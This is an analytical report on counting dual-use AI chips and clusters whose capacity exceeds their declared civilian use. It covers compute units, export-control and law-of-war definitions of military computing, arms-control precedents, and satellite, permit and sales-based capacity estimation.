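# Dual-use AI compute: how to count chips and clusters whose capacity exceeds their declared civilian use

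## Chips, clusters, declarations and the gap between them

Dual-use AI compute means AI chips, and the clusters built from them, that can do both civilian and military work. The racks that screen drug candidates for a hospital group can also train a model to recognize vehicles for an army, without modification. This complicates any agreement or export rule that restricts only military computing. Outsiders can often roughly estimate how much computing a site could deliver, but they know far less about how the site used it and depend largely on what the operator or its government tells them. If the declared civilian work is too small to account for the cluster's capacity, someone has to decide how to classify the remainder.

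### The hardware and its units

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps in parallel, which is most of what training an AI model, or running one, consists of. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the usual examples. One such chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware.)

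A cluster is a set of these chips networked so that they can work on one task. A data center is the facility that houses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that one data center may host several clusters. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, even if no network connects them. A declaration made site by site can therefore combine clusters with different users.

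Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations (multiplications or additions) per second. To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's total 8-bit operations per second by 1.979 × 10^15. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the same H100 performs only about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Two estimates of the same cluster can therefore differ by a factor of two just because they use different precisions.

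US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at 8 bits (1,979 × 8). The figure is nearly the same at 16 bits, because the lower speed and greater bit length offset each other. TPP can also be added across chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, requires applicants for AI chip licenses to state the total aggregated TPP of each item. The February 2025 text of its *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* also set a quota of 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

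Power use is the easiest measure for outsiders to estimate, since a large site's cooling equipment is visible in satellite images, but it is a poor guide to computing capacity. In Epoch AI's figures from late 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than the Colossus 2 site in Memphis (1,037 megawatts against 946) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1.11 million). The computing equipment for 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 85 megawatts at the Memphis ratio and 127 at the Indiana ratio. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

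All of these are rates, which become amounts when multiplied by time. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so it measures capacity whether or not the chip is used. Operations measure the work done, which equals the number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

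None of these units measures everything that matters for military or civilian use. H100-equivalents and TPP measure arithmetic, but running a trained model (inference) also depends on memory and on communication between chips. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for agentic inference (roughly, running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A limit written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in inference capacity.

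### Regimes that have to separate military from civilian computing

Some proposals cover AI chips or data centers regardless of use, so nobody has to classify computing by purpose. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities, and its notes mention that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities. Three other kinds of regime do depend on classifying computing by purpose.

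A cap on military compute is the rule that most needs a count of capacity beyond declared civilian use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that compute limits could become a technically enforceable form of arms control that spares beneficial AI elsewhere. This rests on the hypothesis that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally, which the paper leaves to further research. Baker and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They list limits on military models among the rules that states might one day verify, but remark that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. A state could then respect a generous cap and still build the weapon that worried its neighbors. But if states do agree on a cap, their compliance depends on how much of their compute is military.

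A civilian-only export license sets the permitted military share at zero, so even a small unexplained remainder is a problem. The current American example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 TPP, the class of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, the exporter must certify that the sale does not violate the controls on military end uses and end users, and must list certain remote users of the chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had already justified restrictions on advanced chips by their value for China's military modernization, including the design of advanced weapons.

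Some rules also cover large training runs. Several governments already impose requirements on models trained above a set amount of compute, and Baker and colleagues include public disclosure of training compute among their hypothetical international rules. On its face, a duty to declare training runs applies regardless of the customer. But once states exempt defense work, or let operators report it in a separate confidential return, an operator gains something by labeling a run as civilian or defense.

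Physical separation would make it easier to sort civilian clusters from military ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centers apart from both other computing and sensitive military sites. Other power-hungry work in the same building would make estimates based on electricity use unreliable, and inspectors inside a military base might see things the host needs to keep secret. The paper rates separation from other computing as highly feasible, within one to two years. But customers can use a cluster remotely from anywhere, so its civilian location is weak evidence that the work it runs is civilian, and the definition of military computing is also open to dispute.

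### Three different gaps

A declaration is a state's or operator's own statement of what compute it has and how it uses it. Baker and colleagues rightly treat these two parts separately. Declaring ownership of a cluster reveals relatively little; they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A full declaration of use would contain model weights and training code, the most valuable things an AI company owns, so Baker and colleagues want technology that lets a verifier check such material without seeing it.

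Use is also harder to observe from outside. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes can't show who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI developers rent computing, often under secret deals. We also can't assume that the user is a famous company, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

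People tend to run together three ways in which a declaration can fall short of the facts, and each calls for different evidence.

Undeclared chips may be in a hidden building or in an extra hall of a known one, so closing this gap requires finding the hardware. Smuggling gives some idea of the possible scale. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in breach of export controls through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Smugglers hide chips from Washington but not necessarily from Beijing, so the estimate indicates how much an outside count can miss, not how much is in military use.

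Unexplained hours occur on chips that the operator has declared. Both sides agree that the cluster exists and how big it is, but the declared uses do not account for all the chip-hours available in a year. The excess is capacity minus all declared uses. Calculating it requires reliable figures for both capacity and use.

An operator can account for every hour of a cluster's capacity but declare false purposes for some of those hours, such as "weather forecasting" for a month in which the chips trained a model for the air force. Subtracting declared use from capacity then leaves no gap. Only evidence about the workload itself, or from the people who ran it, can expose the false entry.

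(An operator might also declare a forbidden use truthfully and hope that nobody notices it is forbidden. That is a violation, but the books are correct.)

Closing one gap does not close the others, and a rational violator will use the one where detection is least likely or spread the violation across several. For example, the owner of a declared cluster of 100,000 chips could keep another 10,000 chips undeclared, leave 10% of the declared hours unexplained and mislabel a further 10%. Each violation looks modest, but together they provide as much computing as 30% of the declared cluster. Baker and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that the agreement as a whole is meant to catch.

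### An example cluster

Suppose an operator has a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. That was the size of the leading data centers in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and it is about a tenth of the largest ones now. In the units above it looks like this:

| Unit | Value for the example cluster |
|---|---|
| Peak performance | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
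| TPP | about 1.6 billion |
| Power for computing equipment | about 85 to 127 megawatts, at the ratios of the two sites above |
| Capacity over a year | 876 million chip-hours (100,000 × 8,760) |
| Operations over a year, at 10^15 per second and 40% utilization | about 1.3 × 10^27 |

The operator declares 60% of the year's chip-hours as civilian (525.6 million) and 10% as military (87.6 million). It gives no account of the other 30%, which is 262.8 million chip-hours. In operations, the unexplained part is

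262.8 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 operations on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The excess is about three quarters of Grok 4's training compute. If the chips ran 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the excess would be about 7.5 × 10^26 operations, or one and a half times Grok 4's.

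The known training runs are probably no longer the largest. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a commentator's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the excess is a bit under a third of that. Comparing the excess with published training figures also overstates what it could produce. Those figures generally cover only the final run, as Epoch AI states for its own in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, and developers use much more compute on experiments beforehand. An organization starting from nothing would need part of the 3.8 × 10^26 operations for experiments, so it could not train a model whose final run used that many. An organization that already had the recipe might come close.

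The total also doesn't show how the unaccounted hours were spread over the year. Thirty percent of the year's chip-hours could be 30,000 chips for the whole year or all 100,000 for about 110 days. Only in the second case could one large training run have used the whole cluster. The chips may also have been running existing models instead of training, or doing nothing, since some chips in any large cluster are idle or awaiting repair.

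An agreement might allow military work to take up 20% of the cluster. An operator that has declared 10% military use would then comply as long as no more than a third of the excess is military. Under a civilian-only license, the declared 10% would already be a breach, however the excess is used.

Anyone applying such a rule has to decide whether to count the 262.8 million hours as civilian, military or split between the two, and whether to believe the operator's declaration about the other 70%, which is so far unverified. They also need an accurate figure for the cluster's total capacity, because a small error there can cause a much larger error in the excess. If the cluster is 10% bigger than estimated and the declared hours stay the same, the excess grows by a third.

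## When computing counts as military

Deciding whether the example cluster's 262.8 million unexplained chip-hours were military requires a definition of military computing. The definition could depend on who owns the cluster, who uses it, what the workload does, what the owner or customer intends it for, or where the cluster is located. Each criterion requires different evidence and leaves a different loophole.

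Ownership is the easiest test to apply, because company records are often public, but it doesn't show who rents the chips. Under this test, an air force that rented all its chips from a private company would have no military compute. A test based on the user would count those chips, provided that the verifier can see the customer list, but it would also count the army's payroll processing as military and miss a civilian contractor that designs missiles. A test based on the workload would correct both errors, but someone has to examine the job itself, and even then a model that recognizes trucks might be for a toll road or a drone. Intention helps export regulators because they can ask about it before the chips have run anything, but people's plans can change. Location is visible from space but proves little about who uses the chips remotely.

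### Military end use and military end user

American export law combines use, user and intention. The definitions are in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a section of the export regulations that applies to China, Russia and five other countries. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

An item has a "military end use" if it goes into certain military equipment, or if it "supports or contributes to" the operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, refurbishing, development or production of that equipment. The equipment covered is anything on the US Munitions List, the official list of weapons and other defense articles, and two classes of military items on the Commerce Department's control list (those with classification numbers ending in A018, and the "600 series").

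A "military end user" is a national armed service (army, navy, marines, air force or coast guard), the national guard or national police, or a government intelligence or reconnaissance organization not covered by a separate section. The term also includes any person or entity "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses.

An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the item is intended "entirely or in part" for either a military end use or a military end user. For China, this requirement covers only listed items, but BIS applies the same presumption of denial to military-bound items that need a license for any other reason, as advanced AI chips do.

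The words "in part" set no minimum, so if the exporter knows that an army will rent 1% of a cluster, the chips are partly for a military end user. A license officer can apply this test because the decision is yes or no, but a cap on military compute requires a quantity.

The definitions also produce some odd results. The national police count as a military end user even when they use chips to solve burglaries. A civilian defense ministry isn't listed by name, though it would probably fall under the final clause. The phrase "contributes to the operation" is also broad enough that it arguably covers software that schedules fuel deliveries to an air base, since the software helps keep the aircraft operating.

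### Military objectives and the Gulf strikes

The law of armed conflict has its own definition of a military objective, which determines what an enemy may attack. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is such an objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing all or part of it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian.

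An object can be military by nature, like a tank, or by location, as a mountain pass can be. It can also be military by use, which means its present use, or by purpose, which means its future use. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that use and purpose decide whether a commercial data center is military. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains these rules, but the same rules bind them as customary law.

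The attacks came on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Banks, payment platforms and consumer apps lost service. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also accused the US military of using them for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

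No public evidence confirms this. Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but Klonowska and Schmitt argue that a contract isn't enough, because the particular site must serve the military or be almost certain to do so later. They consider it unlikely that the United States kept its most sensitive work in these buildings, since its rules generally require contractors to store military data on American territory or bases. They think running AI close to the battlefield, where delay matters, is a more likely use than storage.

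Iran's stated reason for the attack may be a legal problem. Klonowska and Schmitt quote state television saying the attack was meant "to identify" the role of the centers, whereas The Intercept (2026) describes the aim as highlighting that role. An attacker has to establish military use beforehand, so if "identify" is the right translation, Iran attacked before doing so. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or nearly certain future military use. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further and calls them likely war crimes. Whether they were depends partly on what Iran knew before the attack, which is not public.

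For counting compute, it matters that this test concerns present and future use. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that a data center doesn't become a target merely because someone once trained a military model there. The test also depends on what the work contributes. Processing intelligence qualifies, but storing personnel files on park rangers does not, even if the rangers work for the Army Corps of Engineers.

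The test is all or nothing, which is its most awkward feature for a compute cap. On the prevailing view, military use of part of an object makes the entire object a lawful target. If an army at war rented 10% of the example cluster to analyze intelligence, the enemy might lawfully attack the whole building, while a cap would presumably count only 10%. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible object counts when weighing whether an attack is excessive. The United States and Israel don't count it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does.

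Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is military must presume it is civilian. An agreement that borrowed both the definition and this presumption would treat all 262.8 million unexplained hours as civilian. But the presumption exists to protect people from bombs, and there is less reason for it when a mistake would instead take away some of an operator's permitted capacity.

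It will often be unclear whether computing is military. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that cloud systems move work between sites according to demand, so an outsider can't tell which algorithms a building is running at any moment. Military and civilian accounts often share machines. Hickey and colleagues, who advise technology companies, suggest labeling military workloads or routing them to separate equipment, but acknowledge that many companies may not be able to do this yet. When a government buys an ordinary commercial service, the only way to separate its work from other customers' may be by end user.

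### Distinguishability and integration

The same difficulty has determined the outcome of earlier arms control talks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two factors that explain much of why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical features, whether military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how each side deploys them, and how fast someone could convert a civilian asset to military use. When distinguishability is low, a verifier needs more information to detect cheating.

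Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of applications and its cost. When integration is high, inspections are risky for the host, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies on both dimensions. Some moved between categories over time, which gave 29 episodes. Typical outcomes were:

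| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits without a dual-use detection problem | Warships between the world wars: limits that states checked with their own intelligence |
| Indistinguishable | Nuclear material: permitted for civilian use, under intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: no agreement |

Long-range rockets are the most instructive case because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known surface pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections,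 and the SALT agreements followed.

During the 1970s, by contrast, satellites and spacecraft became able to do both military and civilian work in similar orbits, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a list of banned anti-satellite systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the Shuttle was harmless. Three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

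Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join anti-satellite weapons in a category they call the "dead zone". They argue that only the code would reveal whether an AI system is military, and that states will refuse to show it for fear of exposing other secrets. Their data leave out components such as microprocessors, so they can't be used to test this forecast directly for AI clusters. The dead zone contains only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, produced a treaty, although a poorly verified one.

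Clusters seem to have low distinguishability on three of the four attributes. The chips are the same, military and civilian models go through much the same training, and conversion can be as quick as starting a different job. Deployment is the exception. South Korea has a dedicated Defense Integrated Data Center, and Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon. If every army kept its computing in such places, military clusters would stand out as missiles in silos did, but these sites would reveal only the military work that a state chose to put there. Buzatu also notes that armed forces buy commercial computing because it is often better than what they could build at comparable speed.

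Integration is harder to judge, because a cluster's workloads differ from its building. The workloads are extremely integrated, and an inspector who examined them might see bank records, commercial model weights and war plans. The building is more like a nuclear plant, since large clusters are expensive and relatively few, and counting the chips in one discloses little about an army's tanks or ships. The dead zone therefore seems to describe checks on use well, but not checks on capacity. Even for checks on use, Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring technology constant. Baker and colleagues want tools that would check a workload without revealing it, and if they worked, inspections would disclose less.

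### Counting companies with military ties

Outsiders can rarely see workloads, so they often count connections between companies instead. The largest such count here is in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, which sells strategic intelligence, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that aims to strengthen American competitiveness in AI.

They identified 207 AI data centers with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating and 101 only announced. They listed 318 owners, operators and technology providers of these sites: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Adding the companies' direct parents brought the total to 856 organizations. Strider screened all 856 and found that 88, or about 10%, had at least one of three kinds of relationship: 59 with the Chinese military, 53 with the defense industry and 29 with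 an entity under US restrictions. Some had more than one kind.

The 10% figure counts organizations, so it doesn't show that 10% of China's AI compute is military. A parent company with a small stake weighs as much as the operator of a huge cluster. The count also groups together organizations with very different ties, such as registered suppliers to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whatever they sell, and customers of restricted companies. Much of the evidence is in Strider's proprietary data, which makes the classification hard to check. The count could also be too low, because the screen went up only one level of ownership and would miss a military customer that doesn't appear in the records.

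Two examples in the report by Strider and SCSP show that a data center's work can differ sharply from what the ties of the companies behind it suggest. An underwater data center off Hainan has partners that include a company under US sanctions and a registered PLA supplier, but the work described there is running chat assistants. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, yet neither of the two state-owned companies that founded it with Huawei is on a US restricted list. Strider and SCSP also concede that there is "no direct evidence" of current military use of the language models made by Zhipu, a registered PLA supplier.

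The same screen would also flag Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle because of their Pentagon contract. A state that wanted to count Chinese compute this way would have to accept the result for American compute.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how the tests apply to four cases, assuming that the sites are ordinary commercial or civilian data centers and that, in the last case, all customers and their work are civilian.

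| Test | Language model used by a defense ministry | Weather model that also serves a navy | Civilian model licensed to an army a year later | Data center whose investors have military ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian | Military if the stakes are large enough |
| User | Military for the ministry's share | Both at once | Civilian during training, military afterwards | Civilian |
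| Workload | Depends on the task | Civilian | Civilian during training, then depends on the task | Civilian |
| Intention | Military in part | Military in part | Civilian at the time of training | Civilian |
| Location | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian for the training cluster | Civilian |
| US end use or end user | Probably military | Arguable | Not when the chips were exported | Not because of the investors alone |
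| Military objective | Only if the work contributes to military action | Possibly, in wartime | Not because of the past training | No |

The defense ministry is the easiest of the four to handle, because the vendor probably bills it separately. In a similar case, Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands and used the cloud to run an OpenAI language model, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. Tests of ownership and location would have classified the Dutch commercial data center as civilian. The user test would have identified the unit's use as military immediately. The workload test would have too, but it would not count the same unit's use of the same model for routine administrative work. How to count the training compute remains unresolved, because the vendor trained the model for all its customers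 and a count of the ministry's queries assigns none of that compute to the ministry.

The weather model's chip-hours can't be divided between civilian and military use. A civilian agency runs one forecast, which fishermen and the navy both download, and it would use just as many chip-hours if the navy did not exist. The whole cluster is military if we count every hour that benefits a navy, but none of it is if we count only the hours added for the navy. Under US export law, a forecast that helps a warship choose its route could be said to contribute to the ship's operation. The law of armed conflict is no clearer. Klonowska and Schmitt cite the Pentagon's manual, which accepts indirect contributions, and a study group of the International Law Association, which requires a close connection between the object and the fighting. Even on the Pentagon's reading, bombing the agency would offer little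 advantage if the navy could get its forecasts elsewhere.

The third case is about timing, and it is the most serious for a cap on military compute. A developer may honestly declare a training run as civilian, and no test would have shown otherwise. A year later the army has the model and has used none of its compute allowance to train it. The army's own use of the model would count, but this may take far less compute than the training did. Companies do change their policies on military use. Buzatu records that OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that Google dropped its commitment against weapons uses in February 2025. After such a change, a company could supply an army with a model it had trained earlier.

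One answer is to track the model instead of the cluster. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China partly does this. According to the law firm Fenwick, exporters must verify that recipients won't pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed to BIS. An agreement could also reclassify the training hours as military once an army licenses the model, but the operator might then exceed the cap for a year that had already ended.

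In the last case only ownership points to the military, so the answer depends on where the rule sets the threshold. BIS's Affiliates Rule extends restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by 50% or more. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that stakes are added together, so two listed investors with 30% and 20% would be enough. A listed investor with 49% would not automatically trigger the rule, even with control of the board. The rule is currently suspended, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. A screen like Strider's has no such threshold and could flag the same data center for a much smaller stake. Neither method would detect the air force if it became a tenant after the investors sold their shares.

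The user test is probably the best starting point for a cap, because cloud companies already need to know whom to bill and for how much. It would need a workload test for civilian contractors that do weapons work, and explicit rules for shared forecasts and for models that are transferred. A site's investors and location are better treated as reasons to look at it more closely. Once states settled on a definition, they would still have to agree on how to convert it into a number of chip-hours.

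## Estimating how much computing capacity exists

A cap on military compute limits only part of a country's capacity, so states need to know the total. Outsiders can estimate this total from satellite images, public records or sales figures, because chips need buildings, power and cooling, and someone has to make and sell them. Inspectors with access can count the chips, which is far more accurate but requires the host's consent.

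### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good clue to it. Epoch AI gets from the cooling to the chips in five steps:

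1. An analyst identifies the type of cooling in a high-resolution image and counts the units and their fans. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones.
2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up.
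3. Multiplying by the number of units gives the site's total cooling capacity. Dividing this by a "cooling overhead", which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, gives the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment.
4. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it, gives the number of chips.
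5. The number of chips and the peak 8-bit speed of each then give the total in H100-equivalents.

Step 4 requires knowing which chips are inside, and satellite images can't show that. Sometimes the owner has disclosed it, but Epoch AI usually infers it from separate estimates of which company owns which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale.

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how this works and where it can go wrong. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute equal one cooling-tower ton, and a ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

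144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

The two figures agree within 1%, so the first two steps worked well here. In the third step, the standard formula would turn 210.5 megawatts of cooling into at least 175 megawatts of IT power, because the cooling overhead at a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2. That is more than twice the 79 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists for each building. Epoch AI's descriptions of the method and the site don't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may also cool something else, but this is a guess.

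The listed power then gives very different amounts of computing depending on the chips. Epoch AI thinks the site uses four types of Google's TPUs, from the v5e to the v7, and expects two more buildings:

| Building | In operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1,975 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1,650 |
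| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 710 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 260 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 200 |

The three existing buildings total 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knew the third building's power but assumed it held the same chips as the first would have estimated its capacity at 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 111,000.

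The estimate also depends on assumptions about when buildings start operating. An image from May 2026 showed the third building almost complete, and Epoch AI assumed that it would open at the end of June. That assumption raised the estimate for the whole site from 88,000 to 199,000.

### How well the method has done in tests

Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the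 true value.

These results are good for a method that starts with counting fans, but they probably overstate its accuracy. Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first, so the 77% to 118% range shows how well the model fits the sites used to tune it. The comparisons also cover only cooling and power. They leave out mistakes about the type of chip, which at Omaha could matter more than everything else combined.

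The worst known error occurred when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Its cooling tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also can't be used on buildings without visible cooling equipment to count. A standard Amazon data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

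Several sources on one site help to catch such mistakes. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The range was wider for xAI's Colossus in Memphis. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so this isn't a fully independent check.)

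The companies that own these sites weren't trying to mislead anyone about their cooling. An operator that expected foreign analysts to count its fans could deliberately use a design like Amazon's.

### Permits, power connections and heat

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit lists how many there are and how powerful each one is. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so these permits can be used to estimate a site's computing capacity. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, and the estimate would then be too low. Many governments don't publish such permits, and those for military sites are probably the least likely to be online.

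Permits and company announcements also describe plans, which may differ from what gets built. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. In the same month Khazna, a company building a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that the foundations were unfinished in an image taken 18 days before the announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Such errors show up well in images because construction changes a large area of ground.

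Grid connections give another estimate of power. At Colossus, FAS inferred that a new substation had a capacity of 150 megawatts because it was about as large as a neighboring one that the local utility had already labeled as 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts, but the estimate had relied on the utility's label. A substation may also serve other customers, and some of a site's power may come from elsewhere. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, so a search around the data center would have missed them.

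Electricity meters measure a site's consumption very accurately, but its capacity has to be inferred. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so a site that averages 70 megawatts could have a capacity of about 88 to 117 megawatts. This method also requires the utility or the host government to share the meter records.

Thermal images show whether equipment is giving off heat, which helps establish whether a building is operating. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones for this. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, and FAS expects it could detect heat from data hall roofs, chillers and substations. FAS leaves testing this to future research, so capacity estimates from thermal satellite images do not yet have an error range.

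### Counting chips from the supply side

Another approach is to estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold, without looking at buildings. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models using what managers tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. The resulting count depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI estimates that the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) brought in about $126 billion, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each but 5 million at $25,000.

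Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided a rare check on these figures when he disclosed the company's shipments through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model had slightly too many Hopper chips and too few of the newer Blackwell chips:

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |

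The Hopper result isn't a fully independent test, because Epoch AI took the disclosure into account when setting some of its prices. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell amounts to 460,000 chips, each faster than an H100, which is enough for more than four clusters the size of the example.

Estimates for other manufacturers are based on weaker evidence. Google doesn't disclose TPU volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from a model of production costs and the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. Its figures for Huawei combine outside analysts' estimates. This is a serious weakness for an agreement that includes China, because the count is much less certain for chips a country makes itself than for chips it buys from Nvidia.

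Access to the manufacturers' records would remove most of the guesswork about prices. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would draw on several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. According to its notes, even classified government programs will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That seems plausible for imported chips, but a government that controls a domestic manufacturer could also control what the manufacturer records. Baker and colleagues would add documents from other suppliers, since data centers need many specialized components besides chips.

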